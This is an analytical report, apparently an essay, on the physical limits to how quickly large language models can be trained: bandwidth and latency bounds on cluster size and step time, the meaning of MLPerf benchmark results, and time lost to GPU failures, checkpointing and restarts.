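By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate, data movement begins to waste much of the hardware when a three-month run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 500 times the size of Llama 3 405B's. A run that large would also have a bigger model. To find out how quickly developers could repeat a run of a given size, we can use an intermediate result, the largest cluster that keeps its utilisation high:

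*largest efficient cluster = batch size × parameters ÷ (4 × layers × experts × d′² × b′)*

Two hardware limits appear in it. The first, *d′*, is the narrowest block of weights a GPU can hold without spending longer exchanging results than calculating them, and it depends on the ratio of arithmetic speed to network speed. The second, *b′*, is the fewest tokens a GPU can process at a time without spending longer reading and writing its memory than doing arithmetic, and it depends on the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed.

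The formula comes from dividing the work as finely as possible in every way. The pipeline has one stage per layer, every expert has its own GPUs, and each layer's matrices are cut into *d′* × *d′* blocks. The number of tokens then limits the number of replicas, because a pipeline without idle time needs about two microbatches per stage, and each microbatch must contain at least *b′* tokens per expert. Multiplying these divisions gives the cluster size.

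For H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight GPUs as a single unit, because the links between servers are the bottleneck. They get a *d′* of 26,400 and a *b′* of 591. With Llama 3 405B's 16 million tokens per step and 126 layers, the formula gives

*16 million × 405 billion ÷ (4 × 126 × 26,400² × 591) ≈ 31,000 servers, or **250,000 GPUs***

This limit is probably too high, because the formula assumes only two weight matrices per layer, but Llama's layers also have a third large matrix and the attention weights. Two matrices of Llama's dimensions in each layer would total only 220 billion parameters, which lowers the limit to about 135,000 GPUs. At the 400 TFLOP/s per GPU that Meta measured, the computing for the whole run would take 8.1 days on 135,000 GPUs, compared with 4.4 days on the larger cluster. Meta used smaller batches early in the run, which would support only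 half as many GPUs and add about a day.

The formula can also give a fractional number of servers per layer, here between 1.25 and 2.3 depending on which parameters are counted. With exactly one server per layer, the limit is 108,000 GPUs and the run takes ten days. With two, the limit is 217,000 GPUs and the run takes five days. The calculation can therefore only narrow the limit to roughly 100,000 to 250,000 GPUs.

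Several assumptions behind this range are optimistic: the GPUs never fail, every transfer that can overlap with arithmetic does so perfectly, and the network is equally fast between any two servers. The most doubtful assumption is that sequences can be split into small pieces without adding any time. With one server per layer, there would be 107 replicas, each receiving about 18 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. To keep 126 stages busy, the software would have to cut these into 252 pieces of 591 tokens, each about a fourteenth of a sequence. For attention, a later piece needs stored results from all the earlier pieces of its sequence, and the simplified model leaves out the time needed to move them. If the software kept sequences whole and used no interleaving, the stages would be idle 87% of the time.

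The formula also understates the limit because its values of *d′* and *b′* are for GPUs working at their peak speed, and Meta's reached only 40% of it. Slower GPUs need less data per second. Arithmetic speed enters the formula three times, twice through *d′*² and once through *b′*, so using Meta's measured speed would raise the limit about fifteenfold. That figure isn't believable either, since Meta's GPUs fell short of their peak partly because they were waiting for data. Bandwidth alone probably doesn't rule out a run of five to ten days, but the formula doesn't show that one would work.

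### What happened when Meta doubled its GPUs

The theory can be checked against Meta's measurements for one doubling, from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs at the same batch size. Speed per GPU fell by 7%, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. By the interleaving formula, halving the number of sequences per replica raises the idle share from 5.5% to 10.5% and lowers speed per GPU by about 5%, so pipeline idle time accounts for most of the loss.

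Doubling the number of GPUs again by adding replicas would have helped Meta much less. Each replica would have had 8 sequences for 16 stages, so about half the stages would have been idle at any moment. If each layer-sized piece of work takes one unit of time, 16 sequences take 143 units to get through Meta's pipeline and 8 take 135, so twice as many GPUs would have shortened the step by only 6%.

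A sequence has to go through all the layers in order, and in Meta's layout only eight GPUs work on it at a time. To go much faster, Meta would have needed to put more GPUs on each sequence. It could have split the layers further with tensor parallelism, or used context parallelism, which divides the tokens of one sequence among several GPUs. Meta did use context parallelism for the late training phase on long texts. With this method, GPUs have to exchange the intermediate results that attention needs, and in Meta's software they waited for the exchange to finish. The wait was short compared with the attention arithmetic on very long texts, but at 8,192 tokens that arithmetic is a much smaller part of the work.

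The high utilisation at 16,384 GPUs is therefore weak evidence that the same layout would work on 100,000. A developer would need a different layout, and the formula suggests only that the network could support one.

### Benchmarks that finish in minutes

The best-known public tests of training speed seem to show far shorter times. In MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, companies compete to train a model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. In version 6.0, published in June 2026, the fastest result for Llama 3.1 405B was 7.07 minutes, on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. Nvidia concludes from the results that companies can cut training that normally takes months to "minutes or hours".

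That conclusion is wrong for a full run because of the benchmark's rules. As MLCommons' *About MLPerf Training* explains, the test starts from Meta's finished model. The organisers replace its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, with one that has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. The model then adapts to the new tokens, and timing stops when it predicts held-out text well enough. The organisers had tried starting from a model trained on 32 billion tokens, but training was still so unstable at that point that results varied too much from run to run.

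The benchmark involves very little training. In the 2025 round, NVIDIA reported that 512 GB200s took 121 minutes and that training reached up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GPU. At that speed, the GPUs would have processed about 3 billion tokens, or 1/5,200 of Meta's 15.6 trillion. If the 7.07-minute run processed a similar number, training on all of Meta's tokens at the same pace would take about 26 days, compared with Meta's 67 days of computing on twice as many older GPUs.

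Such short tests also depend heavily on their settings. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, Hewlett Packard Enterprise describes running the 405B test on a single rack of GPUs, in a division with looser rules. The test first took 475 minutes. On the same hardware, shortening the warm-up (the early phase in which the learning rate rises) cut this to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. Warm-up can take up most of a benchmark, though it hardly matters in a run of a million steps.

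MLPerf is more useful for comparing clusters of different sizes. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek-V3 test at three cluster sizes, and Nebius ran the 405B test at two in an earlier round.

| Test | GPUs | Minutes | Speed-up from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, CoreWeave | 2,048 | 5.54 | — |
| | 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 |
| | 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Nebius | 512 | 244.6 | — |
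| | 1,024 | 124.5 | 1.96 |

CoreWeave's training ran only 2.7 times as fast on four times as many GPUs, though the company calls this "near-linear". Its largest cluster used 46% more GPU-time than its smallest to reach the same quality. In the same round, the network company Cisco reported 76% to 80% efficiency when it doubled the number of GPUs in language-model tests with much smaller models. Nebius achieved nearly perfect scaling, but its clusters were small enough that each GPU still had plenty of work.

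The 2025 round had a better result at large scale. Performance on the 405B test reached 90% of the ideal as systems grew from 512 to 8,192 GPUs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. DeepSeek-V3 has only 37 billion active parameters, less than a tenth as many as the 405B model, so it has less arithmetic per token to overlap with communication between GPUs. This may be why it scaled less well.

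None of these tests keeps the batch size fixed. In the benchmark for a smaller Llama model, MLCommons lets participants choose the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length within limits, and under the 405B rules, the learning rate is calculated from the batch size. A slowdown can therefore come from communication, the extra tokens that larger batches need, or fixed overheads that take up a larger share of a two-minute run. This mixture helps in judging how fast a whole run could go, since a developer in a hurry would also use both larger batches and faster steps.

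Throughput figures give a better estimate of how long a full run would take. NVIDIA reports 6,338 tokens per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3 on its newer GB300s. At that speed, 8,192 of them would process the model's 14.8 trillion tokens in 3.3 days. If the speed per GPU dropped as much as it did in CoreWeave's results between 2,048 and 8,192 GPUs, the run would take 4.8 days. DeepSeek took 54 days on 2,048 older GPUs.

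### Clusters of 100,000 GPUs

Strong scaling means doing the same job faster with more accelerators. Companies often support claims of good scaling with measurements of weak scaling instead, in which the job grows with the cluster, usually through a larger batch, so each GPU keeps the same amount of work. Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster*, a summary of a post by Microsoft, gives a weak-scaling efficiency of 99.8%, which means that steps took almost no longer as the cluster grew. This is good evidence about the network, but it doesn't measure how much faster the GPUs could finish a step of fixed size. NVIDIA's earlier test was also weak scaling, because the number of GPUs and the batch size both grew fourfold.

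*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test, a short run at Meta on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings. Each GPU sustained about 450 TFLOP/s, slightly more than in Llama 3's run. If the run used 16-bit numbers, this was 45% of the H100's peak.

Meta's engineers achieved this by giving the GPUs a very large amount of work in each step. The model had several trillion parameters, and each step took about 20 seconds. At the measured speed, that is about 23 times the arithmetic in a Llama 3 405B step. To train Llama 3 405B in ten days, the same cluster would need to finish each step in 0.9 seconds, and the test gives no evidence that it could.

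In this cluster, links between sections of a building, and between buildings, can carry only 1/2.8 of the traffic that the GPUs could send. (In the network Meta used for Llama 3, the ratio between sections was 1/7.) The engineers therefore divided the GPUs into 12 replicas of 8,192 and kept the heavier and more urgent traffic inside each replica. Only the gradients had to travel between replicas, which they could do during the backward pass. Steps of less than a second would leave far less time to overlap that traffic with computation.

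### What rack-scale systems change

In the H100 clusters described above, only the eight GPUs in a server share the fastest links. Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems connect 72 GPUs in a rack this way. Microsoft gives the speed per GPU as 1,800 gigabytes per second within a rack and 100 between racks. The first figure adds up both directions, so the links within a rack are probably about nine times as fast as those between racks.

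Tensor parallelism is much more useful when faster links connect a larger group of GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for *d′* can be applied to single GPUs inside a rack. For a GB200, which has a peak speed of about 2,500 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, it gives a *d′* of about 3,700. Llama 3 405B's matrices are large enough for about 64 blocks of that size, so 64 GPUs could share a layer where Meta used eight. With Meta's 128 replicas and 16 stages, that would make 131,000 GPUs without reducing the number of sequences in each pipeline. In theory, this avoids the problem that Meta would have met at its next doubling.

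Rack-scale systems also help in other ways. According to NVIDIA, the GB300's larger memory lets developers split a model across fewer GPUs, which reduces traffic between them. In its DeepSeek-V3 tests, the company improved performance by 8% by overlapping nearly all the expert-parallel communication with computation. Balancing the pipeline stages to within 1% saved another 4%.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured progress comes from the racks themselves. On the 405B test in 2025, 512 GB200s were 2.2 times as fast as 512 GPUs of the previous generation, but the individual chips are also more than twice as fast. Because the two clusters were the same size, the comparison doesn't show how far the newer system can scale before its utilisation drops.

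Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also considered H100 servers with 4.5 times the usual bandwidth between them. Because *d′* is squared in the formula, about 20 times as many servers could share each layer. Each GPU's part of the model might then be small enough to stay in the fast memory on the chip, which would remove the main-memory limit as well. The fixed delay of each operation and message, rather than bandwidth, would then be the main limit on the size of the cluster.

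## The minimum time that consecutive steps must take

Even with unlimited accelerators and bandwidth, a training run would take time, because layers and steps have to run in order and every operation or message takes at least a few microseconds. For Llama 3 405B, these delays add up to one to two hours by the simplest count.

### Deriving the limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify each layer to two matrix multiplications, the second of which needs the output of the first. In a model with *L* layers, a batch therefore goes through 2*L* multiplications in a row on the forward pass. The backward pass contains twice as many, but spare GPUs can calculate the weight gradients on the side, since no other layer waits for them. This leaves another 2*L* multiplications in a row:

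*minimum time per step = 4 × L × t*

Here *t* is the shortest possible time for one multiplication, including the exchange of results between the GPUs that share the layer. Multiplying by the number of steps gives the limit for the whole run:

*minimum duration = 4 × L × t × tokens ÷ batch size*

The number of accelerators doesn't appear in either formula, and neither does the width of the layers.

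To estimate *t*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications of different sizes on an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Below a certain size, shrinking the matrices stopped saving time, and each multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds (µs). The GPU needs this time to start and finish the operation and to reach its memory. They doubled the figure to 9 µs to allow for the network. This allowance is optimistic, since they also give about 10 µs as typical for an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one server.

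### The limit for Llama 3 405B

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, so a step takes at least 4 × 126 × 9 µs, or 4.5 milliseconds. Meta's steps took about 5.9 seconds each by the earlier estimate, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts them at 6.2 seconds. That is about 1,300 times as long as the minimum. At the minimum step time, 1.15 million steps would take about an hour and a half.

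This count is too low for Llama, which runs attention before the layer's other two multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that attention runs alongside them, as it does in some models. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a standard layer has four multiplications in a row, each followed by an exchange of results when many GPUs share the layer.

Epoch AI used this stricter count in an analysis of how far training could grow by 2030. It also allowed 9.2 µs for an all-reduce within a server, which makes 13.7 µs per multiplication. Between servers, the delay is longer and grows with the number taking part, because standard software passes results along a branching tree. For *M* servers with *N* participating GPUs in each, its formula is

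*t = 7.4 µs + 2 × (0.6 µs × N + 5 µs × log₂ M)*

With 16 servers and an average of 2.75 GPUs in each, this gives about 50 µs.

Newer hardware and software have shorter delays. Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every Microsecond Matters*, cut the time for a small all-reduce on four GB200s from 11.0 to 2.37 µs. Ordinary versions make every GPU stop, often twice, until it has a signal from all the others, and each stop takes more than 1 µs. In the new version, a GPU can tell from the data itself that the data has arrived. Starting an operation has also become quicker. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a gap of 0.8 µs between operations on a B200 that replays a prerecorded sequence. Together, the all-reduce and the gap take about 3.2 µs, though this total excludes the multiplication and applies only to GPUs that share the fastest links.

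| Assumptions for Llama 3 405B | Minimum step | Minimum run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 multiplications per layer in each direction, 9 µs each | 4.5 ms | 1.5 hours |
| 4 multiplications, 9 µs | 9.1 ms | 2.9 hours |
| 4 multiplications, 13.7 µs (within one server) | 13.8 ms | 4.4 hours |
| 4 multiplications, 50 µs (across 16 servers) | 50 ms | 16 hours |
| 4 multiplications, 3.2 µs (newer hardware, fastest links only) | 3.2 ms | 1 hour |

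The 16-hour figure is the most realistic for H100s, because a developer trying to approach the limit would have to spread each layer over many servers.

### Why nobody could train this fast

To do a step's arithmetic in 4.5 milliseconds, Meta would have needed about 21 million H100s, even if each had kept the speed it reached in the real run. The chips would have been slower than that because each multiplication would have been too small. At 400 TFLOP/s, a multiplication that takes 9 µs involves matrices only about 1,200 numbers wide, and H100 measurements behind the simulation in *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching* suggest that multiplications this small reach only about 15% of the chip's peak speed. Sending the results between servers would take about 120 µs at the network speed used in the previous section, more than ten times the 9 µs allowed. The fixed delays alone would also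 have used up the 9 µs.

Reaching the minimum also requires the whole batch to go through each layer at once, which leaves nearly every stage of a pipeline idle at any moment. With one layer per stage, the schedule that avoids this idle time needs about 2*L* microbatches, and each stage performs six multiplications per microbatch, two forward and four backward. A step then takes at least 12 × *L* × *t*, three times the minimum. For Llama, that would be 13.6 milliseconds per step and a little over four hours for the run.

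Neither version includes the time to combine gradients across replicas and update the weights at the end of each step. A run therefore can't be finished in hours, but fixed delays account for almost none of the months that runs take. Even in a week-long run, with steps of about half a second, the 50-millisecond minimum would be only a tenth of each step.

### How the limit grows with model size

Larger models usually have more layers and train on more tokens, so they need more time at the minimum. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model that can finish in a given time has

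*parameters = batch size × time allowed ÷ (80 × L × t)*

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, this gives about 440 trillion parameters. Training such a model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, almost 60,000 times as much as Grok 3 took. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that beyond roughly **10³¹ FLOP**, no number of GPUs could finish a run in three months.

Total compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so halving the time allowed cuts the largest possible run to a quarter. On the same assumptions, the limit is about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for a one-week run and 2.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a one-day run. Even the one-day limit is eight times the compute used in Grok 3's run.

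Training becomes inefficient long before it becomes impossible. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of H100s training a dense model for three months, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once the run exceeds **2 × 10²⁸ FLOP**, the point given earlier where data movement begins to waste hardware. The threshold for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its bandwidth.

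For training runs between 2 × 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP, extra GPUs add less and less speed. Once fixed delays take up the whole step, doubling the number of GPUs halves their utilisation without making the run faster. A developer would probably run out of money before reaching this limit, because a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per GPU-hour.

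### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The simple calculation keeps batch size and the number of layers fixed. In the full simulation, batch size grows as compute to the power 1/6, on the theory that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls. This gives about 9 million tokens at Llama 3 405B's compute, less than Meta used. The number of layers grows as parameters to the power 0.27, a relation fitted to models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022. This gives 120 layers for a 405-billion-parameter model, close to Llama's 126. The effects of the two kinds of growth roughly cancel out, so the simple calculation and the simulation agree.

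Faster growth in batch size would greatly raise the amount of compute at which utilisation falls. With the growth that Zhang and colleagues measured, Epoch AI puts that point at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, two orders of magnitude higher. An older DeepSeek formula, in which batch size grows as compute to the power 0.33, would raise it to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Batches might also stop growing at 16.8 million tokens, the plateau that Merrill and colleagues found. If depth kept increasing as before, the absolute limit for a three-month run would then be about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still close to 10³¹.

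The evidence on depth is weaker. The fitted relation describes how many layers developers have used, which may be more than they needed. Epoch AI cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Designing a model with half as many layers would halve the minimum duration, but nobody has shown that it would learn as well at this scale.

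**Tokens per parameter.** Developers often train smaller models on much more data than 20 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 405B used nearly 39. With the same compute, ten times as many tokens per parameter means a model about a third as large trained on about three times as much data. The smaller model has fewer layers, but the minimum duration rises about 2.3-fold if the batch size stays the same. If batches grow with the data as Zhang and colleagues found, the minimum duration rises by only a third. A smaller model also has narrower layers, which leaves less work to divide among GPUs.

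A sparse (mixture-of-experts) model needs less arithmetic per token, but this doesn't shorten the minimum duration, which depends only on the number of steps, the number of layers and the delays. Two models with the same depth, data and batch size have the same minimum even if one needs a tenth of the compute. Sparse models also have to send tokens to their experts and wait for the slowest one. Sparsity shortens the minimum duration only if it allows larger batches. The simulation assumes that batch size can grow as the square root of the number of experts, which moves the drop in utilisation on H100s from 2 × 10²⁸ to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but there is little evidence for this assumption.

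**Hardware.** If *t* fell to a tenth, the largest possible run would be 100 times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this is about the most that anything like current technology could achieve, since *t* would then be 0.9 µs, only a few times the delay of reading a GPU's main memory. Cutting delays helps efficiency much less if bandwidth stays the same. In their simulations of dense models, the drop in utilisation moved to 10²⁹ FLOP with a tenfold cut in delays alone, to 4 × 10²⁹ with only the change of linking all GPUs at the speed found inside a server, and to 5 × 10³¹ with both.

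Epoch AI found that delays had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware performance. The result from Shen and colleagues suggests that software still had room to improve, at least within a group of closely linked GPUs. But their all-reduce is within 7% of the hardware's minimum, so further large gains would need different hardware.

### Trading GPUs for faster steps

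Long before reaching any of these limits, a developer can train faster by accepting poor efficiency. In the study of repeated data, Min estimated how much faster this would be on H100s with the batch fixed at 1,024 sequences, or about 4 million tokens. The estimates below compare the layout that processes the most tokens per GPU with the one that finishes a step soonest.

| Parameters | GPUs, efficient layout | Time per step | GPUs, fastest layout | Time per step | Speed-up | Increase in GPU-hours |
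|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 0.60 s | 1,024 | 0.22 s | 2.7 | 2.9 times |
| 8 billion | 512 | 1.00 s | 2,048 | 0.60 s | 1.7 | 2.4 times |
| 32 billion | 2,048 | 1.95 s | 8,192 | 0.70 s | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 70 billion | 4,096 | 2.10 s | 32,768 | 0.56 s | 3.75 | 2.1 times |

The smallest model gets faster because each GPU processes one sequence at a time instead of eight. Each replica of the largest model already processes only one sequence, so the extra GPUs have to divide the model. Its fastest layout spreads each layer over eight GPUs instead of four and uses four pipeline stages instead of one.

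Doubling the number of stages again would use 65,536 GPUs and slow the step slightly, from 0.56 to 0.59 seconds. The first few stages help mainly by leaving each GPU with fewer gradients to exchange. Adding stages doesn't get a sequence through the layers any faster, because the sequence can occupy only one stage at a time. By Min's formulas, taking one sequence through the model accounts for about 0.34 of the 0.56 seconds.

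These figures are projections from a fitted model, and Min did not time the layouts. The point where the gains stop also depends on two restrictions: at most eight GPUs share a layer, and they can't divide a sequence between them. Racks that link 72 GPUs at full speed would relax the first restriction. For an 80-layer model like Llama 3 70B, fixed delays set a minimum step time of 2.9 milliseconds by the simplest count, less than a hundredth of Min's fastest time.

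*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports measurements for a smaller increase, from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs, when training a model called Internal-2T with 12,288 sequences (about 100 million tokens) per step. Each GPU was 9% faster on the smaller cluster, so doubling the number of GPUs made training 1.83 times as fast, close to the 1.86 calculated earlier for Meta. The larger cluster had only one sequence per GPU, so another doubling at the same batch size would have to divide the work more finely.

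Fixed delays can already slow training on thousands of GPUs. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* reports about 80% strong-scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs, and attributes part of the difficulty in scaling to delays that added up even when the network had enough bandwidth. As part of the solution, the developers put five layers instead of two in each section of the pipeline, which reduced the number of messages.

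Min's 3.75-fold gain probably doesn't carry over to Llama 3 405B, because Meta's layout already included most of the changes that produce it.

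## Hardware failures, restarts and lost time

The estimates so far assume that no accelerator fails during the run. But on a cluster of ten or twenty thousand GPUs, something breaks every few hours, and in ordinary training one broken GPU stops all the others. Adding GPUs shortens the computing time but makes breakdowns more frequent, so the total time spent restarting hardly changes.

### Why one failed GPU stops the run

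Most large runs train synchronously, meaning that all the GPUs finish a step before any of them starts the next. If one GPU stops responding, its replica of the model can't finish its share of the batch, the all-reduce that sums the gradients can't complete, and every other GPU has to wait. The usual communication software also needs a full list of participating GPUs when the job starts, so thousands of healthy GPUs have to reconnect when a single one is replaced.

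Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, and Salpekar and colleagues, in their work on Meta's cluster of about 98,000 GPUs, give times for the stages of a restart:

1. Detection takes about a minute if the failure leaves an error message. A GPU that hangs leaves none, and by default the software may wait 30 or 60 minutes before it gives up.
2. Diagnosis means finding the faulty machine. It takes 2 to 15 minutes when the error message is clear, but ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half on a hang.
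3. Replacement took up to five minutes at Meta when the system shut down the whole job and requested machines again.
4. Reconnecting took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
5. Loading the software and the last checkpoint took about as long on large clusters as on smaller ones.
6. The first step could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software had to compile code and fetch data.
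7. Finally, the GPUs repeat the work they had done since the last checkpoint. On average, this is half the work between two checkpoints.

Even after Meta's engineers had put a lot of effort into shortening restarts, a restart on about 98,000 GPUs still took up to 10 minutes. Their breakdown of that time doesn't include detecting the failure or repeating lost work.

### Llama 3's record

While training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Forty-seven were planned, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The table compares their causes with those Salpekar and colleagues report for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs.

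| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% |
| GPU main memory | 17% | 23% |
| Software bug | 13% | 7% |
| Network switch or cable | 8% | 5% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 8% | 6% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 18% |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 1% | 5% |

GPU faults of all kinds caused 64% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions. Meta states 59%, but that doesn't match its own counts. Faulty GPUs mattered much less in the later job, because Meta had fixed specific faults and removed unreliable GPUs more aggressively.

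Meta needed significant manual work after only three of the interruptions, and over 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. Less than 5.4 of the 54 days were lost, which averages to at most about 17 minutes per interruption, including repeated work.

### How often larger clusters fail

If machines fail at random and independently, a job on twice as many machines fails twice as often:

*time between failures = 1 ÷ (machines × failures per machine per day)*

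*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) checked this rule against 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters with 24,000 A100s in total. The rule fitted well for jobs on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. The paper projects a failure every 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for jobs on 131,072.

Failure rates from different clusters are easier to compare as GPU-hours per failure. Meta's 16,384 GPUs ran for 21.2 million GPU-hours during the 54 days, so Llama 3's run averaged one interruption per 45,600 GPU-hours. The table converts other published rates the same way, assuming eight GPUs per machine.

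| Cluster or job | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures on 16,384 GPUs | On 100,000 | On 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's larger research cluster | 29,500 | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B, planned interruptions included | 45,600 | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 82,000 | 5.0 hours | 49 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,500 | 5.1 hours | 50 minutes | 20 minutes |

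ByteDance's figures are in a similar range. Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents in a three-month run and 125 in a one-month run, both on 9,600 GPUs. If the runs used all the GPUs throughout, that is roughly one incident per 120,000 GPU-hours in the longer run and one per 56,000 in the shorter run. The shorter run trained a mixture-of-experts model, which needed more custom code and therefore more restarts to change or repair that code.

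Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures on 100,000 GPUs at 18 minutes, but the failure rate in their own 32,000-GPU job implies about 50 minutes. They don't explain the difference. A new cluster spread over four buildings could well be less reliable. However, the failure rate on Meta's larger research cluster also implies exactly 18 minutes, so the figure may be a projection from older hardware.

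Failure rates also change over time, and on the larger research cluster they ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days within a year. A driver bug caused many of the failures in one period, and bad network links on a handful of machines caused many in another. In the same cluster, 24 faulty machines, 1.2% of the total, affected 13% of daily jobs. Finding and removing such machines cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. A developer planning a very short run has good reason to test the hardware thoroughly before starting, because a week of frequent failures could cover the whole run.

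### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints often takes time away from training, but saving them rarely means repeating more work after each failure. Suppose each save pauses training for a time *w*, failures come every *M* on average, and the software saves at intervals of *t*. Then

*share of time lost = w ÷ t + t ÷ 2M*

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

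*best interval = √(2 × w × M)*

Kokolis and colleagues use this rule, known as the Daly–Young formula. At the best interval, the share of time lost is √(2*w* ÷ *M*). The table applies the formula at Llama 3's failure rate.

| Pause for each save | Best interval on 16,384 GPUs | Time lost | Best interval on 250,000 GPUs | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 41 minutes | 24% | formula fails | — |
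| 10 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 4.5% | 1.9 minutes | 17% |
| 1 second | 2.4 minutes | 1.4% | 36 seconds | 5.5% |

The formula holds only when failures are much rarer than saves. With a failure every 11 minutes, the five-minute pause that Kokolis and colleagues assume for their research clusters would leave hardly any time to train between saves. They calculate that a job on 12,000 GPUs could spend 90% of its time on useful training only if the pause fell to about ten seconds or the failure rate fell to less than a sixth of its original level.

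### Restart time doesn't shrink with more GPUs

The 67 days of computing for Llama 3 405B come to 26.3 million GPU-hours. At one interruption per 45,600 GPU-hours, the run meets about 580 interruptions. Spreading the same work over 15 times as many GPUs makes failures 15 times as frequent but the computing 15 times as short, so the number stays the same. The time lost in restarts is therefore added to the computing time and doesn't depend on the number of GPUs:

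*duration = GPU-hours ÷ GPUs + failures × time lost per failure*

At 10 minutes per failure, **the restarts take four days**. At one minute, they take about ten hours.

| GPUs | Computing time | Running time between failures | Elapsed time lost, 10 minutes per failure | Elapsed time lost, 1 minute per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 67 days | 2.8 hours | 6% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 11 days | 27 minutes | 27% | 4% |
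| 250,000 | 4.4 days | 11 minutes | 48% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 days | 3 minutes | 79% | 27% |

The time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work after failures shrinks on a larger cluster, but only with the square root of the number of GPUs. If each save pauses training for ten seconds, the lost time falls from about three days on 16,384 GPUs to 18 hours on 250,000.

The table also understates the time lost to slow restarts, because it assumes that nothing fails during a restart. On 250,000 GPUs, a 10-minute restart would have only about a 40% chance of finishing before the next failure. Wan and colleagues mention 30 minutes as a typical interval between checkpoints in older systems. Only about one attempt in 16 would run that long without a failure, and the rest would lose all work since the last checkpoint. With random failures, 10-minute restarts and 30-minute intervals, the 4.4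 days of computing would take about 58 days, not much less than on 16,384 GPUs.

The figure of 580 depends on how much of Llama 3's record carries over to a shorter run. Planned maintenance could wait until after a run of a few days, which leaves about 520 unexpected failures. But a developer who accepts poor utilisation to finish sooner uses more GPU-hours and so has more failures, with half the utilisation leading to twice as many.

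Faster chips can reduce the number of failures in a run. If a GPU works twice as fast and breaks down no more often, the run needs half as many GPU-hours and has half as many failures. But newer chips may well break down more often. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as A100s that had less than half as much memory.

### Faster restarts

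ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, shortens nearly every stage of a restart. It checks GPUs, network links and operating systems every few seconds, and detects most hardware faults within 2 to 60 seconds instead of waiting for a timeout. If a job hangs, it compares what the software on each machine was doing. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so the exceptions suggest where the fault is. ByteRobust then removes the whole group of machines that shares a pipeline, even though usually only one or two of them are faulty, because searching for the exact machines would keep thousands of GPUs idle.

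ByteRobust also keeps spare machines ready with their software loaded. For a job on 1,024 machines, Wan and colleagues calculated that four spares would be enough in 99% of cases, since machines rarely fail together. When developers only want to change the code, it keeps the existing machines and software environment. On 16,384 GPUs, this cut the time to resume a job from 768 seconds to 65.

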